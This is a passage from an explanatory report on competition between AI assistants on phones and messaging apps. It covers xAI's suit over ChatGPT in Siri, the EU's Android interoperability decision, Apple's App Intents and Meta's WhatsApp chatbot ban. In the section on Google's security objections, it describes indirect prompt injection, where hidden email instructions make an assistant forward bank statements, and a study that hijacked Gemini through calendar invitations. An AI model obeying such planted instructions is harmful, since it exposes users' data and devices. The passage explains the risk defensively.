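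Apple and OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. Apple's lawyers wrote that it was "widely known that Apple intends to partner with other generative AI chatbots", according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Denies Harming Musk’s xAI by Teaming Up With OpenAI* (2025). Both companies disputed xAI's calculations about prompts and said the deal covered only a few iPhone features. OpenAI added that xAI could not show that the agreement was exclusive and was trying to avoid this problem by calling the contract's terms "legally irrelevant", according to MLex's *OpenAI files reply in support of dismissing X Corp. US antitrust claims* (2025).

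Judge Mark Pittman let the case continue on November 13, 2025. In a brief order, he said that the decision should not be read as a judgment on the merits and that he would consider factual disputes later, according to CTV News' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now*. He thought these questions were better resolved at summary judgment, when a court rules on the evidence the parties have gathered before a trial.

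On September 14, 2026, xAI and X Corp, by then both part of Musk's SpaceX, asked the court to dismiss their claims against Apple but not those against OpenAI. Neither side disclosed the terms of the agreement (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). The next day, OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see the terms, arguing that they might undermine the remaining claims (Law360, *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). If Apple had promised Grok a place in Siri, for example, OpenAI could have used that as evidence that its own deal excluded nobody. The court refused because it found that the settlement was not relevant to the case against OpenAI (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

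OpenAI has to defend the agreement without Apple, which designed the feature, wrote the set-up screens and chose which chatbots to allow.

### Can a disappointing placement still harm a rival?

xAI describes ChatGPT's place in Siri as an advantage large enough to distort a market, while OpenAI says that it brought little. Both could be right to some extent, because the same position may be worth more to an obscure product than to a famous one. Most people who wanted a chatbot in late 2024 had already heard of ChatGPT, and many had the app. Fewer had tried Grok. In the example above, OpenAI gained only two of the six weekly users because it already had the other four. For Grok, nearly all six might have been new. There are more than a billion iPhones in use, so even two users in a hundred would be over 20 million people. A gain of that size could disappoint OpenAI and transform a smaller company.

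This helps xAI only if Grok would have had many users in Siri. Apple would presumably have put Grok on the same menu as ChatGPT, behind the same set-up steps and for the same little-used functions. If hardly anyone reached ChatGPT that way, the same would have been true of Grok.

The feature also seems unlikely to have given OpenAI an unbeatable supply of data from users' prompts, because it was little used. Siri receives an enormous number of requests, but most are for things like timers, calls and the weather, and ChatGPT received only those that passed every step. Apple's promise that OpenAI would not store requests from people who had not signed in further reduced the requests' value for training.

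xAI is on firmer ground about exclusivity. Apple refused to promise OpenAI two years as its only partner, yet ChatGPT was still the only outside chatbot that people could choose in Siri in mid-September 2026, 21 months after the launch. OpenAI got in practice most of what Apple had refused to put in the contract. Apple may have had harmless reasons for this, such as the delays to Siri, but a rival that wanted to be in Siri was shut out all the same.

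In the Microsoft case, the American court asked whether conduct was reasonably capable of preserving a monopoly when the company engaged in it, so xAI can cite OpenAI's expectation in 2024 that the deal would bring it many users. But xAI also wants damages, which require proof of actual losses, and low use of the feature makes large losses hard to believe.

OpenAI told the court that its market share fell during the period, while Google, Anthropic, Meta and Grok gained users. This weakens xAI's case but doesn't settle it, because OpenAI's share might have fallen further without the Apple agreement. The agreement seems unlikely to have made much difference, though, if people used the feature as little as OpenAI says.

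On the present evidence, the agreement probably did xAI little harm. This doesn't show that defaults matter little for AI, because ChatGPT was never the iPhone's default assistant. Its poor results in Siri are to be expected if most people keep their default settings.

### Choosing an assistant in iOS 27

iOS 27 reached iPhones in mid-September 2026 with a Siri app that looks like a chatbot, with a text field, attachments and a list of past conversations. It starts with Siri. To use ChatGPT instead, a user presses and holds the text field, taps "Ask…" and picks ChatGPT from a small menu, as described by Mendes (2026), in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, who tried a version that Apple had released for testing in June. That is quick for someone who knows about it. But nothing on the screen tells a new user to hold down a text field, and those who want ChatGPT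 badly enough to learn the gesture probably have its app already.

A programmer known as pdfu found signs that Apple has built more than this. TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri* (2026) describes two systems in the code of iOS 27 and the matching version of macOS. When the article came out on September 15, users could not turn on either system, and Apple had not confirmed its plans.

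| | Available in iOS 27 | Found in its code |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in the Siri app | Yes, after the user chooses it | |
| Claude or another model as a further choice in Siri | No | Yes; pdfu demonstrated it on a Mac |
| Another company's model in place of Siri's own server model | No | Yes; pdfu identified OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as one provider |

The system for adding Claude works like the current ChatGPT option. In pdfu's demonstration, when a user asked Siri to have Claude create a reminder, Claude interpreted the request, but Siri created the reminder because that required access to one of Apple's own apps. Claude also made a CSV file, a simple table, by itself. Siri could not yet make CSV files.

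The other system would change more. Siri normally sends difficult requests to a model on a server, and this code would let an outside company's model handle them instead. That model would work out what to say or do, and Siri would then say or do it. A user who picked Claude once in the settings would get it every time they pressed the assistant button.

Anthropic might still have mixed feelings about such an arrangement. Claude would answer the requests, but people would hear Siri's voice and see Siri's screen. If Apple also kept the conversation history, Anthropic would be in much the same position as Google is now, unless the user signed in with a Claude account. Being an option on the menu would bring Claude fewer requests but might bring it more customers.

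Code in an operating system is weak evidence of what a company will release. Apple may be testing the system, preparing it for one region, or keeping an alternative ready for its next negotiation with Google. The DMA can cover virtual assistants, but the duty to show users a choice of assistants on first use applies only to those the EU Commission has designated. Constantin reports that the Commission had not designated any by September 2026. TechSpot therefore overstates the law when it predicts a release on the grounds that the DMA requires built-in chatbots to offer a choice of models. Apple does have a more general duty to let people change certain defaults in iOS, and lawyers could argue about how far that extends to Siri.

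The EU Commission could designate Siri under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) without changing the law. European broadcasters asked it to do so in March 2026, pointing out that the Commission had already designated the iPad's operating system even though it did not meet the usual thresholds. In its first review of the DMA, in April, the Commission called the law "well-suited" to AI and saw no need to amend it.

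A choice screen might help ChatGPT more than Grok, because people will probably pick a name they know, and in AI that is often ChatGPT. When Russia's competition authority made Google offer Android users a choice of search engine in 2017, Yandex, a search company already popular there, gained a substantial share. Google introduced a similar screen in the EU in 2020, and few people chose another search engine.

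### Gemini and its rivals on Android

Google can put its assistant on its own Pixel phones without another company's permission, but other manufacturers make most Android phones. Samsung is the largest of them. On the Galaxy S25, which Samsung announced in January 2025, holding down the side button opened Gemini instead of Samsung's own assistant, Bixby.

Google paid for Gemini's place on Samsung's phones. Peter Fitzgerald, a Google executive, testified in April 2025 that Samsung received a fixed monthly sum for each device and a share of Gemini's revenue, under a contract of at least two years. The amounts remained secret, though a government lawyer called the total "enormous". Google was paying for placement of its assistant, as it had for its search engine, some months after Judge Amit Mehta ruled against it over search.

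| Placement | Who pays | What the user must do | Name the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search in Safari | Google pays Apple | Nothing | Google |
| ChatGPT in Siri, from 2024 | Neither, at the outset | Turn it on and agree to send requests | ChatGPT |
| Gemini models in Siri | Apple pays Google, reportedly | No separate Gemini set-up | Siri |
| Gemini on Samsung phones | Google pays Samsung | Little or nothing | Gemini |

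Rivals testified that this was hard to compete with. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, said his company had tried and failed to make a deal with Samsung. An executive from Perplexity, a smaller AI search company, said Motorola had wanted to make Perplexity the default assistant on its phones, but a contract with Google prevented it, so Motorola could only preinstall the app. These witnesses wanted the judge to restrict Google, so they had reason to blame its contracts rather than their own offers. Still, Perplexity reached a deal with Motorola, which suggests that Motorola was interested in its product.

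### The US search remedies

On September 2, 2025, Mehta decided what Google must do about its search monopoly. His earlier ruling had not found that Google monopolised AI assistants, but he included the Gemini app in the restrictions so that Google could not protect its position in AI with the contracts it had used in search. He wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". Google may no longer:

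- make exclusive agreements to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or Gemini;
- require a phone maker to install or favour one of these products in order to get the Play Store or other Google apps;
- make payment for one product depend on the placement of another;
- make payment depend on keeping a product in place for more than a year;
- stop a partner from offering a competing search engine, browser or AI product.

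Google is still allowed to pay for placement. The government had asked Mehta to ban such payments, but he thought a ban would seriously harm companies that depend on the money, such as the makers of smaller browsers. He also thought AI companies had the money and products to compete for placements in a way that older search engines never could. He declined to make Google sell Chrome and did not require choice screens. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed soon afterwards.

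The court's decision should help a company like Perplexity get onto phones. Google can no longer keep it off by threatening a manufacturer's access to the Play Store, which few Android phones outside China can do without. In February 2026 Samsung announced that the Galaxy S26 would include Perplexity alongside Gemini and Bixby, and that users could call it by saying "Hey Plex". Samsung might have included Perplexity without the decision, since the two companies had been in talks for some time.

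The decision does less to restrict deals for the default position. A phone can have five assistants installed, but its side button opens only one. Google can pay Samsung to assign that button to Gemini, as long as Samsung can reconsider each year and Google does not pay to keep Perplexity off the phone. Competitors can bid at each renewal, but Google will usually be able to outbid Perplexity, and a bidding war would mostly enrich Samsung.

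For iPhones, the remedy allows Apple to collect payments from Google for search while buying Gemini models from it, but Google cannot make either agreement conditional on Apple promoting the Gemini app. An outsider would have difficulty telling whether two such large agreements between the same companies had influenced each other.

### The EU's Android case

The European Commission had objected to similar contracts in 2018, when it fined Google €4.34 billion, mainly for how Google licensed Android apps. Manufacturers that wanted the Play Store had to preinstall Google Search and Chrome and promise not to sell phones that ran unapproved versions of Android. Google also paid some of them not to install any other search engine.

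To show that preinstallation mattered, the EU Commission compared Android phones with phones that ran Microsoft's Windows Mobile. In 2016, more than 95 percent of searches on Android phones that came with Google's apps went to Google. On Windows phones, which came with Bing, less than 25 percent did. People who bought a Windows phone may have liked Microsoft's products more than most, so the gap may exaggerate the effect of preinstallation, but taste alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

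In 2022 a lower EU court rejected the part of the decision about payments for exclusivity and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. It accepted the rest, including the argument that people tend to keep what comes with a phone. Google appealed again, and the EU Court of Justice upheld the fine on July 2, 2026.

The judgment concerns search and browsers, but its reasoning would easily extend to an assistant. If Google made manufacturers install Gemini to get the Play Store, it would be using their dependence on the store to place an assistant they might otherwise leave out. Mehta's decision expressly forbids this in the United States. In the EU, Google would risk another fine under ordinary competition law, and the DMA gives the Commission a quicker way to act.

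The main weakness of the Android case was how long it took. The final judgment came almost eight years after the fine, about twice as long as ChatGPT has existed, and long after Microsoft had given up on Windows phones.

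## Access to the phone's own functions

Someone who prefers Claude to Gemini, for example for planning trips, can still find it the weaker assistant on an Android phone because the operating system allows Google's software to do things that Claude can't. Saying "Hey Google" starts Gemini even when the phone's screen is off, but no phrase starts Claude. If a friend asks in a chat about the user's flight, Google's software on some phones can find the flight number in an email and offer it as a reply, while Claude has no access to the chat. Most of these differences remain even if the user makes Claude the default assistant.

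*Alphabet specification proceedings*, the European Commission's guide to its July 2026 decision on Android, describes many of these functions as "almost exclusively available to Gemini". About 60 percent of mobile users in Europe have Android phones.

### What the built-in assistant can do

A wake word is a spoken phrase, such as "Hey Google", that starts an assistant. Having the phone's main processor listen for one all day would drain the battery, so Android splits the work. A small model listens for anything that resembles the phrase. It runs on a low-power chip, in an isolated process that cannot reach the network. A stronger model on the main processor then checks any likely match.

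Android reserved the low-power chip for listening to Google and the phone's manufacturer, according to Nibeaudeau (2026) in *A big win for Android interoperability*. Nibeaudeau develops the Android app for Home Assistant, which controls lights, heating and other home devices and has its own voice assistant. The app had to listen with the main processor instead, which raised its battery use from roughly 1 percent to 15 percent. The green dot that warns of an active microphone stayed on permanently. Android would also keep the app listening after a restart only if users made Home Assistant their default assistant in place of Gemini. The battery figures come from one developer, but any outside assistant would face the same problem.

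A manufacturer can share its own access, as Samsung did with Perplexity. But an outside company then needs a deal with each manufacturer, and Perplexity can negotiate those deals far more easily than Home Assistant can.

Buttons and gestures have had similar restrictions. In 2024 9to5Google made Amazon's Alexa the default assistant on a Pixel 8 Pro and found that this switched off Google's Circle to Search, which lets people look up something on the screen by drawing around it. iPhone users can start Siri by saying its name, but they cannot start other companies' assistants that way. They can assign an outside assistant to the Action button on newer models, and since December 2025 Apple has let users in Japan, where a new competition law applies, assign one to the side button.

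An assistant also needs information about what the user is doing, some of which is on the screen and some in messages, emails and calendars. Google's services can search data from many Android apps together through AppSearch, a shared store on the phone, whereas an outside assistant has to get the data app by app. A user can link a Gmail account to ChatGPT over the web, but this doesn't give it data that apps keep only on the phone. ChatGPT can also use what is on the screen, but only after the user sends a screenshot or starts sharing, so it cannot offer help unprompted when a friend asks about a flight.

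Knowing the flight number is of limited use if the assistant can't check the passenger in. Android has two ways for an assistant to act inside other apps:

- With App Functions, an app's developer lists actions that an assistant may call directly, such as sending a message or creating a note.
- With Computer Control, the assistant opens the app in a separate virtual window and operates it as a person would, while the user does something else.

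The second method works even if the developer has done nothing to support it, but Google reserved it for its own services. An outside assistant could usually open the right app, but the user had to finish the task.

Phones also limit what apps can do in the background, mainly to save power. These limits affect tasks that need the phone itself, such as detecting that the user has reached the airport. They have little effect when ChatGPT is writing a report, because that work happens on OpenAI's servers and continues after the user locks the phone.

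Finally, some models run on the phone. They answer faster than a model on a distant server, work without a connection and can keep private data on the device. Google preinstalls its small Gemini Nano models on many Android phones and lets outside apps use them, though without guaranteeing the performance that its own services get. Apple has let apps use its own on-device model since 2025. An outside company can also supply its own model, but if four apps each install a 3-gigabyte model, the models take up 12 gigabytes. Running models on the phone matters least to OpenAI, whose best models are too big for a phone. A small application company gains more, because it pays a model provider for every request it sends to a server and nothing for those the phone handles.

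### The Android decision of July 16, 2026

The DMA's interoperability duty, in Article 6(7), covers the hardware and software features that a gatekeeper's own services use through the operating system. The gatekeeper may restrict access to protect the system's integrity, but only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate and that it can justify. The article does not mention wake words or screen automation, so Google and its competitors could disagree about how it applied to Gemini. Article 8(2) lets the EU Commission settle such questions by specifying what a gatekeeper must do.

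The European Commission opened the Android case on January 27, 2026, and had six months to finish it, according to the timetable in its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*. It published draft measures on April 27, took comments from other companies, and adopted the final decision on July 16. Ordinary competition cases can take a decade to produce remedies, according to Bruegel (2026). This case was quick partly because the Commission did not have to prove that Google had broken the law. It could not fine Google at this stage, but the measures are binding, and Google could face the DMA's usual fines if it ignores them.

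The decision covers 11 functions. For five of them, Google may require an assistant to obtain a certificate first.

| Function | What an outside assistant must be able to do | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Home button or navigation bar | Open with a long press and receive information about the screen | No |
| Wake word | Respond to its own phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Data that apps store on the phone | Search it in one place, if the app and the user have agreed to share it | Yes |
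| Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions without the user asking | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Structured integration | Use actions that apps offer, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps in a separate window | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness and Bluetooth | Yes |
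| The system's on-device models | Use them with the same performance as Google's services | No |
| Its own on-device models | Run them on the same terms as Google's and share them with other apps | No |
| Background running | Work off-screen under the same rules as Google's apps | No |

Accounts of the decision disagree about the number of functions. The April draft had 13, with proactive suggestions and integration with Google's own services listed separately. The EU Commission's final list has 11, because it puts suggestions under context-aware intelligence and Google's apps under structured integration. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary from Wolters Kluwer, counts 12 remaining functions, with integration with Google's services still separate.

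The deadlines also vary. Google must make the changes in Android 18, the next major version, and legally no later than August 1, 2027. Some reports give July because the European Commission's press release, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), said that users would start to benefit "as of July 2027". Google has until Android 19, and no later than August 1, 2028, to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time. In the year between the two deadlines, someone who wants Home Assistant to respond to its own phrase may therefore still have to give up "Hey Google".

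Google may not charge for access, and it must provide access on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. Outside assistants' access has to be as effective as Google's, without needless settings or extra steps, and Google cannot limit it to the phone's default assistant. Home Assistant's users would then no longer have to choose between its wake word and Gemini. When Google adds something to one of the 11 functions, outside assistants must get it at the same time as Google's own services. If Google creates a function outside the list, the general duty in Article 6(7) still applies, but the EU Commission might have to specify again what that duty requires.

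Under the decision, manufacturers can still preinstall assistants and sell the default position, so Google can keep paying Samsung to have the side button open Gemini. Manufacturers also don't have to add hardware, so a cheap phone without the low-power chip will not support efficient wake words for any assistant. The DMA does not require Google to change anything outside the EU.

The timing also favours Google. The draft would have required changes in early 2027, but the final version lets Gemini keep most of its advantage for a year after the decision. People may get used to Gemini before a competitor can offer the same functions.

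### Certification and Google's discretion

The five restricted functions let an assistant draw on personal data, operate apps or change settings. Google may limit them to services that meet standards for privacy, security and integrity, but may not add commercial requirements. It must publish draft terms by February 1, 2027, and must publish final terms and start taking applications by May 1. Google or an independent certifier then has four weeks to assess each AI assistant. A company that applies on the first day should have an answer about two months before the deadline for Android 18, which leaves time to fix a problem and apply again. Other kinds of service apply through a separate process.

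Wolters Kluwer objects that this lets Google judge its own competitors. The functions that need a certificate are roughly the ones that matter most for competing with Gemini, and some of the criteria are vague. An assistant may have to show "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the dangers of software that acts by itself. Deciding whether a competitor's assistant is adequately hardened is a matter of judgement, whereas an official can test whether an API works. Google also approves the independent certifiers, can revoke certificates, and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users severe and immediate harm.

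The EU Commission had been stricter with Apple. In March 2025 it specified how Apple must open iOS to other companies' devices, such as headphones and watches. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission held that the choice of who benefits "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper", and that a gatekeeper may not restrict other companies merely because it does not trust them. Yet Google may now ask whether an assistant's developer keeps up with new AI vulnerabilities and has procedures for monitoring them, which comes close to asking whether the developer is trustworthy.

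Wolters Kluwer suggests that the EU Commission may consider AI assistants riskier than connected devices. That seems the most likely explanation, and the risk is a good reason for some screening. A faulty assistant could read someone's email and send money, which faulty headphones cannot do. The risk is a weaker reason for letting Google choose the appeals body, because applicants that Google rejects need an independent appeal.

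The vague criteria are also likely to hurt small developers more than OpenAI or Anthropic. If Google rejected ChatGPT, the EU Commission would quickly hear about it, and OpenAI could pay for any audit. Home Assistant has a small team, and its users often run the voice assistant on their own equipment. A system that reliably turns lights on and off might fail a test of advanced reasoning, although it needs little reasoning for that task.

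Wolters Kluwer found two other changes that make the decision harder to enforce. The draft required Google to publish a series of progress reports, but the final version requires a public version of only one kind of report unless the EU Commission asks for more. The draft also often required a specific API, while the final version more often requires a result, such as the ability to register a wake word, and lets Google choose the method. Outside developers can test a documented API themselves and complain if it doesn't work. Without a documented API, the Commission may have to compare how Gemini and another assistant behave on real phones.

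The broader wording makes it harder for Google to comply by offering an API that technically exists but works badly, an advantage to which Wolters Kluwer gives too little weight. Such an API could satisfy a narrow rule, but a duty to make access equally effective also covers speed, battery use and ease of use. Nibeaudeau worries about Google doing this, but finds some reassurance in that standard.

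### Google's security objections

Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who manage Android security at Google, argued in an August post, *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, that the decision undermines Android's basic security model. Twelve outside security experts signed the post. Several work for firms that test or certify products, so they are well qualified to comment, but their firms could also earn money from a certification scheme.

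Kleidermacher and Liderman's specific objections are stronger than their statistic on scams. They cite $442 billion in annual losses, which they describe as roughly 1 percent of the world's economic output, but it is closer to 0.4 percent. More importantly, the figure covers scams of every kind and doesn't show how much opening these functions would add to the losses.

They object that any app could get ambient data without a certificate, including continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen. Ambient data is indeed not among the restricted functions on the EU Commission's list. They also call this background access "hidden", which is harder to accept, because the Commission says the conditions for consent and awareness are the same as for Google's services. According to Nibeaudeau, Google can still require the user's consent, show when the microphone is on and let people withdraw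 permission.

Those safeguards work well against an app that people would refuse if they understood it, but less well when a scammer on the phone is telling a frightened person which button to press, or when an abusive partner sets up the device. A malicious app that listens continuously could also collect far more than one that works only when open. It is odd that an assistant can listen to a room all day without a certificate when it may need one to dim the screen, and Google has the better argument on this point.

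Google's second complaint is that users must be able to bypass certification and give any app functions such as screen automation. The EU Commission's guide says only that users decide which services get access, and does not mention a bypass. If Google is right about the text, the bypass would help people who run their own assistant at home and cannot get it certified, but it would also help scammers, who are skilled at talking people through warnings. It would be reasonable to show a prominent warning before another app gets access to someone's banking app, even if the warning put off some honest users.

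Google's third complaint is that independent certifiers could approve apps without any oversight by Google or the manufacturer. By Wolters Kluwer's account of the measures, this is exaggerated. A certifier can approve an assistant without asking Google, but Google approves the certifier and can later suspend the assistant or revoke its certificate. Google also wants a veto over each approval, which would reduce the certifiers to advising Google, a competitor of the companies they assess.

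Consent does little to prevent indirect prompt injection. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise an email that contains hidden instructions to forward the user's bank statements. The assistant may mistake these for the user's own instructions. No permission screen would reveal a problem, because the company is honest and the user has agreed to let its assistant read email and send messages. More access makes such an attack worse, because an assistant that can only read the email cannot forward anything.

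Gemini has this weakness too. In 2025 researchers hid instructions in calendar invitations and got Gemini to operate devices in a home. Keeping other assistants out would give attackers fewer programs to target, but it would not make Gemini safe. Certifying assistants is more sensible than excluding them, and the requirement that they be hardened against such attacks is relevant, though compliance is hard to measure. Methods for testing AI agents are still developing, so a certificate would offer only limited reassurance.

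Google also argues that the decision conflicts with EU cybersecurity law, which requires manufacturers to limit the ways an attacker could get into a device. The EU Commission replies that those laws continue to apply. Google may be right about the conflict, but it will still have to find a design that satisfies both sets of rules. One option is to open a function through an isolated process. Home Assistant's workaround for wake words needed constant access to the microphone. Nibeaudeau expects the new system to confine the first stage of listening to a process that cannot send audio anywhere, so replacing the workaround with that system may improve privacy.

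Android's existing practice also weakens the general argument. Kleidermacher and Liderman praise arrangements in which manufacturers vet an outside AI company and give it deeper access. So Google accepts that an outside assistant can safely have such access if someone competent vets it first. The remaining dispute is narrower than the public warnings suggest. It is mostly about who does the vetting and whether an assistant without a manufacturer's backing can apply.

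### Google's appeals

Google announced on September 29, 2026 that it was challenging the EU's orders in court. Its senior director for competition, Oliver Bethell, said they would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Google is also challenging a second decision of July 16, which requires it to share anonymised search data with other search engines, and with AI chatbots that offer search, from January 2027.

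Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google has challenged both the Android decision and the search data order at the EU's General Court. Case number T-639/26 could belong to either challenge. An appeal does not automatically suspend an EU decision, so Google must meet the 2027 deadline unless the court orders otherwise. The case could easily last beyond that deadline.

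### How an app offers its actions to Siri

Apple has a similar system for actions on the iPhone, called App Intents, but has built it around Siri. To let people reserve a table by voice, for example, a restaurant-booking company's developers describe the action in code and specify that it needs a restaurant, a time and the number of guests. They can also describe the app's content, such as restaurants and past bookings, so that Siri can identify "the Italian place from last month".

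When someone asks Siri for a table for two on Friday, Siri's model chooses the action, fills in the details it has and prompts the user for any that are missing. iOS then runs the booking app's code, often without opening the app. The code makes the booking and returns a confirmation, which Siri reads out or shows in a small panel.

Apple has extended this access slowly. In 2016 it let outside apps work with Siri in a few categories, such as messages, payments and ride booking. App Intents, released in 2022, let developers define almost any action, but people mostly had to run these actions through Apple's Shortcuts app or say a prepared phrase. In 2024 Apple added standard descriptions of actions in categories such as mail and photos, which its AI models could recognise more flexibly. Since releasing Siri AI, Apple has shown developers a preview of an addition that will let any app offer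 its content and actions to the assistant.

This design is safer than letting an assistant press buttons on the screen. The developer decides which actions exist, and can offer table bookings while leaving out account deletion. Redesigning the app's screens also does not break these actions. But developers have to describe each action before an assistant can use it. Agents on desktop computers, by contrast, can already operate many programs without an API.

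### What an app maker gains and gives up

When an assistant can operate apps, people use them in situations where they otherwise wouldn't. They can book a table while driving, or ask for something they had forgotten the app could do. Small companies might benefit most, because Siri could find a useful action in an app that the user hasn't opened for months. The EU Commission makes the same argument for Android, and expects developers to get more engagement when outside assistants can use their apps.

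In return, the app maker gives up the chance to show customers its own screen. A restaurant booking company uses that screen to display restaurants that have paid for prominence, suggest a more expensive menu and remind people of its name. If Siri handles the whole request, the customer sees little or none of this. The company still receives the booking and probably the customer's details, but it no longer controls how the customer sees the options.

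To illustrate the cost with invented numbers, suppose the company handles 1,000 bookings a day and earns a $1 fee on each, plus an average of 40 cents per booking from restaurants that pay to be displayed prominently. It earns $1,400 a day. If 300 of those customers start booking through Siri, it loses $120 a day in advertising revenue. Siri must then bring in 120 additional bookings a day, 12 percent of the original number, for the company to break even. A company that earned money only from advertising would lose revenue on every customer who moved, while a subscription service would lose almost nothing.

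The choice of supplier could matter more than the screen. When someone says "get me a taxi" rather than "book me a taxi with Uber", Siri has to select an app, perhaps by asking the user or reusing their last choice. If several companies offer the same action, they may have to compete to be selected, as they now compete for a place in search results. Apple would then hold a position like Google's in search and could charge for selection or favour its own services, though there is no evidence yet that it plans to.

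An individual app maker has little power to resist this. If one taxi company withholds its actions, Siri can use another's, so each has a reason to join even if all of them would be better off staying out. A company whose customers ask for it by name can hold out longer. Banks may stay out because they would have to deal with the complaints if an assistant paid the wrong person.

On Android, the EU decision lets developers choose which structured actions to offer and lets users decide whether to share them. Screen automation gives developers less control. The EU Commission's guide requires the user's consent for it but does not mention the developer's. If a food-delivery company declined to offer any actions, assistants might still order through its app.

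Each action that a developer writes for App Intents gives Siri an advantage over assistants that can't call that action. Thousands of companies may add to Apple's advantage over ChatGPT this way, even if they have no reason to prefer Siri. Under the EU decision, equivalent work for Android will benefit every certified assistant.

### Siri AI and the EU

When Apple released Siri AI with iOS 27, it left out iPhones in the EU. In June 2024 Apple had also said it would hold back Apple Intelligence from the EU because of the DMA, and iPhone users there did not get it until spring 2025. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, called the 2024 announcement a "stunning" declaration that Apple was limiting competition.

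The DMA allows Apple to release an assistant, but Article 6(7) covers iOS as well as Android. If Siri AI can read the screen, search personal data and act inside apps, competing assistants can therefore demand equally effective access to the functions it uses. By keeping Siri AI out of the EU, Apple weakens their claim to those functions there, but also deprives its European customers of the product.

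Apple objected to such access in May 2026 in comments on the draft measures for Android. Apple (2026) argued that AI systems are too unpredictable for an operating system to give them direct access to personal data and other apps, and that users cannot meaningfully manage consent for many apps with continuous, overlapping permissions. It also objected to giving competitors free use of technology that had cost billions of dollars to develop. Apple acknowledged that the draft had no legal effect on iOS but warned that applying the same measures there would dismantle the iPhone's security model.

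Part of Apple's criticism was out of date two months later. Apple had complained that the draft prevented effective vetting, but the final decision introduced certificates for the five restricted functions. Its argument about consent still holds, especially for ambient data. Its complaint about free use is mostly an objection to the DMA itself, which requires free access. Apple also pointed out, correctly, that OpenAI and Samsung have no comparable duties, but neither controls an operating system that the EU Commission has designated.

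The security risks also do not fully explain why Siri AI itself should be absent from the EU. Apple considers its own assistant safe enough for people in other countries, and the DMA allows proportionate measures to protect the system from outside assistants. Apple's stronger reason for caution is that the EU Commission might reject the safeguards Apple thinks necessary after it has built them and released Siri AI. Apple has some grounds for that fear, because the Commission interpreted the integrity exception narrowly in its March 2025 decision.

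Apple proposed a compromise in which an outside assistant would pass the user's request to a trusted agent inside the operating system. That agent would check the request against what the user had asked for, then carry it out, so the outside assistant would never have direct access to the data or apps. The unreleased code in iOS 27 works similarly, letting Claude interpret a request for a reminder while Siri creates the reminder.

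This would limit the damage from a hijacked assistant, and it would also let Apple see every request and decide which ones its agent could fulfil. Assistants would do some tasks worse, because they often have to read something before they can make the right request. For example, to move a dinner to an evening when two people are free, an assistant needs to see their messages about their plans. If Siri AI had to use the same agent, with the same limits, Apple would have a reason to make the agent good, and competitors would have much less to complain about.

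## Withdrawing or pricing access: AI assistants on WhatsApp

On WhatsApp, Meta took away access that other companies had already built products on, whereas Apple and Google mostly withhold functions that outside assistants never had. Meta announced a ban on competing AI assistants in October 2025. In March 2026 it allowed them back in some countries for a fee, which the EU Commission considered no better than the ban.

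### A chatbot as a WhatsApp contact

Businesses use the WhatsApp Business API to connect their computer systems to WhatsApp. An airline, for example, can use it to send boarding passes and answer passengers' questions. OpenAI used the same API for ChatGPT. A user saved ChatGPT's phone number as a contact and sent it a message, without needing a ChatGPT account. WhatsApp passed the text to OpenAI's servers, and the model's answer came back through the API as an ordinary chat message.

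Meta sorts the messages that businesses send into four categories, according to *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner* (Gomes, 2026), by a commissioner at CADE, Brazil's competition authority. Marketing messages, order updates and one-time passwords follow templates, and Meta charges for each message. The fourth category, customer service, is for free-text replies, which a business can send within 24 hours of the user's latest message. From November 2024 until October 2026, Meta let businesses in general send these replies free. It told CADE that it had expected them to send paid messages as well.

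Nearly every message an AI assistant sent on WhatsApp was free because it answered a user's question. A shop that answered customers for free might later pay to send them advertisements, but ChatGPT had little reason to do so. Meta therefore earned almost nothing from carrying a competitor's traffic.

### Who depended on it

OpenAI had the most users on WhatsApp but probably needed it least. OpenAI said in *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025) that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT there. That figure seems to include everyone who ever tried it, while ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by August 2025, so WhatsApp probably accounted for well under a tenth of its use. OpenAI told people to install its app and link their accounts before the ban, because WhatsApp had no way to export their chats. Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot, which also left WhatsApp,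 had their own apps and websites too.

Luzia and Zapia, two smaller assistants popular in Latin America, were in a weaker position. They also had apps and websites, but they told CADE that most of their Brazilian users reached them through WhatsApp. About 148 million people in Brazil use WhatsApp. According to Gomes, moving users to a separate chatbot app is also harder because it would use up their mobile data, while Brazilian operators often don't count WhatsApp towards a customer's data allowance. Poke, an American assistant that people text, was also built around messaging services.

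Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, doesn't need the API. It launched in WhatsApp in Brazil in October 2024, with a button inside the app. Even when other assistants had free access, users had to find them and add them as contacts.

### The ban, and the first orders against it

On October 15, 2025, Meta published new terms for the API that barred AI companies from using it to offer AI as the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality". The terms let Meta decide "in its sole discretion" what counted as primary. An airline could still use an AI model to answer questions about luggage, but OpenAI could no longer offer a general-purpose chatbot. The ban applied to new assistants immediately and to existing ones from January 15, 2026.

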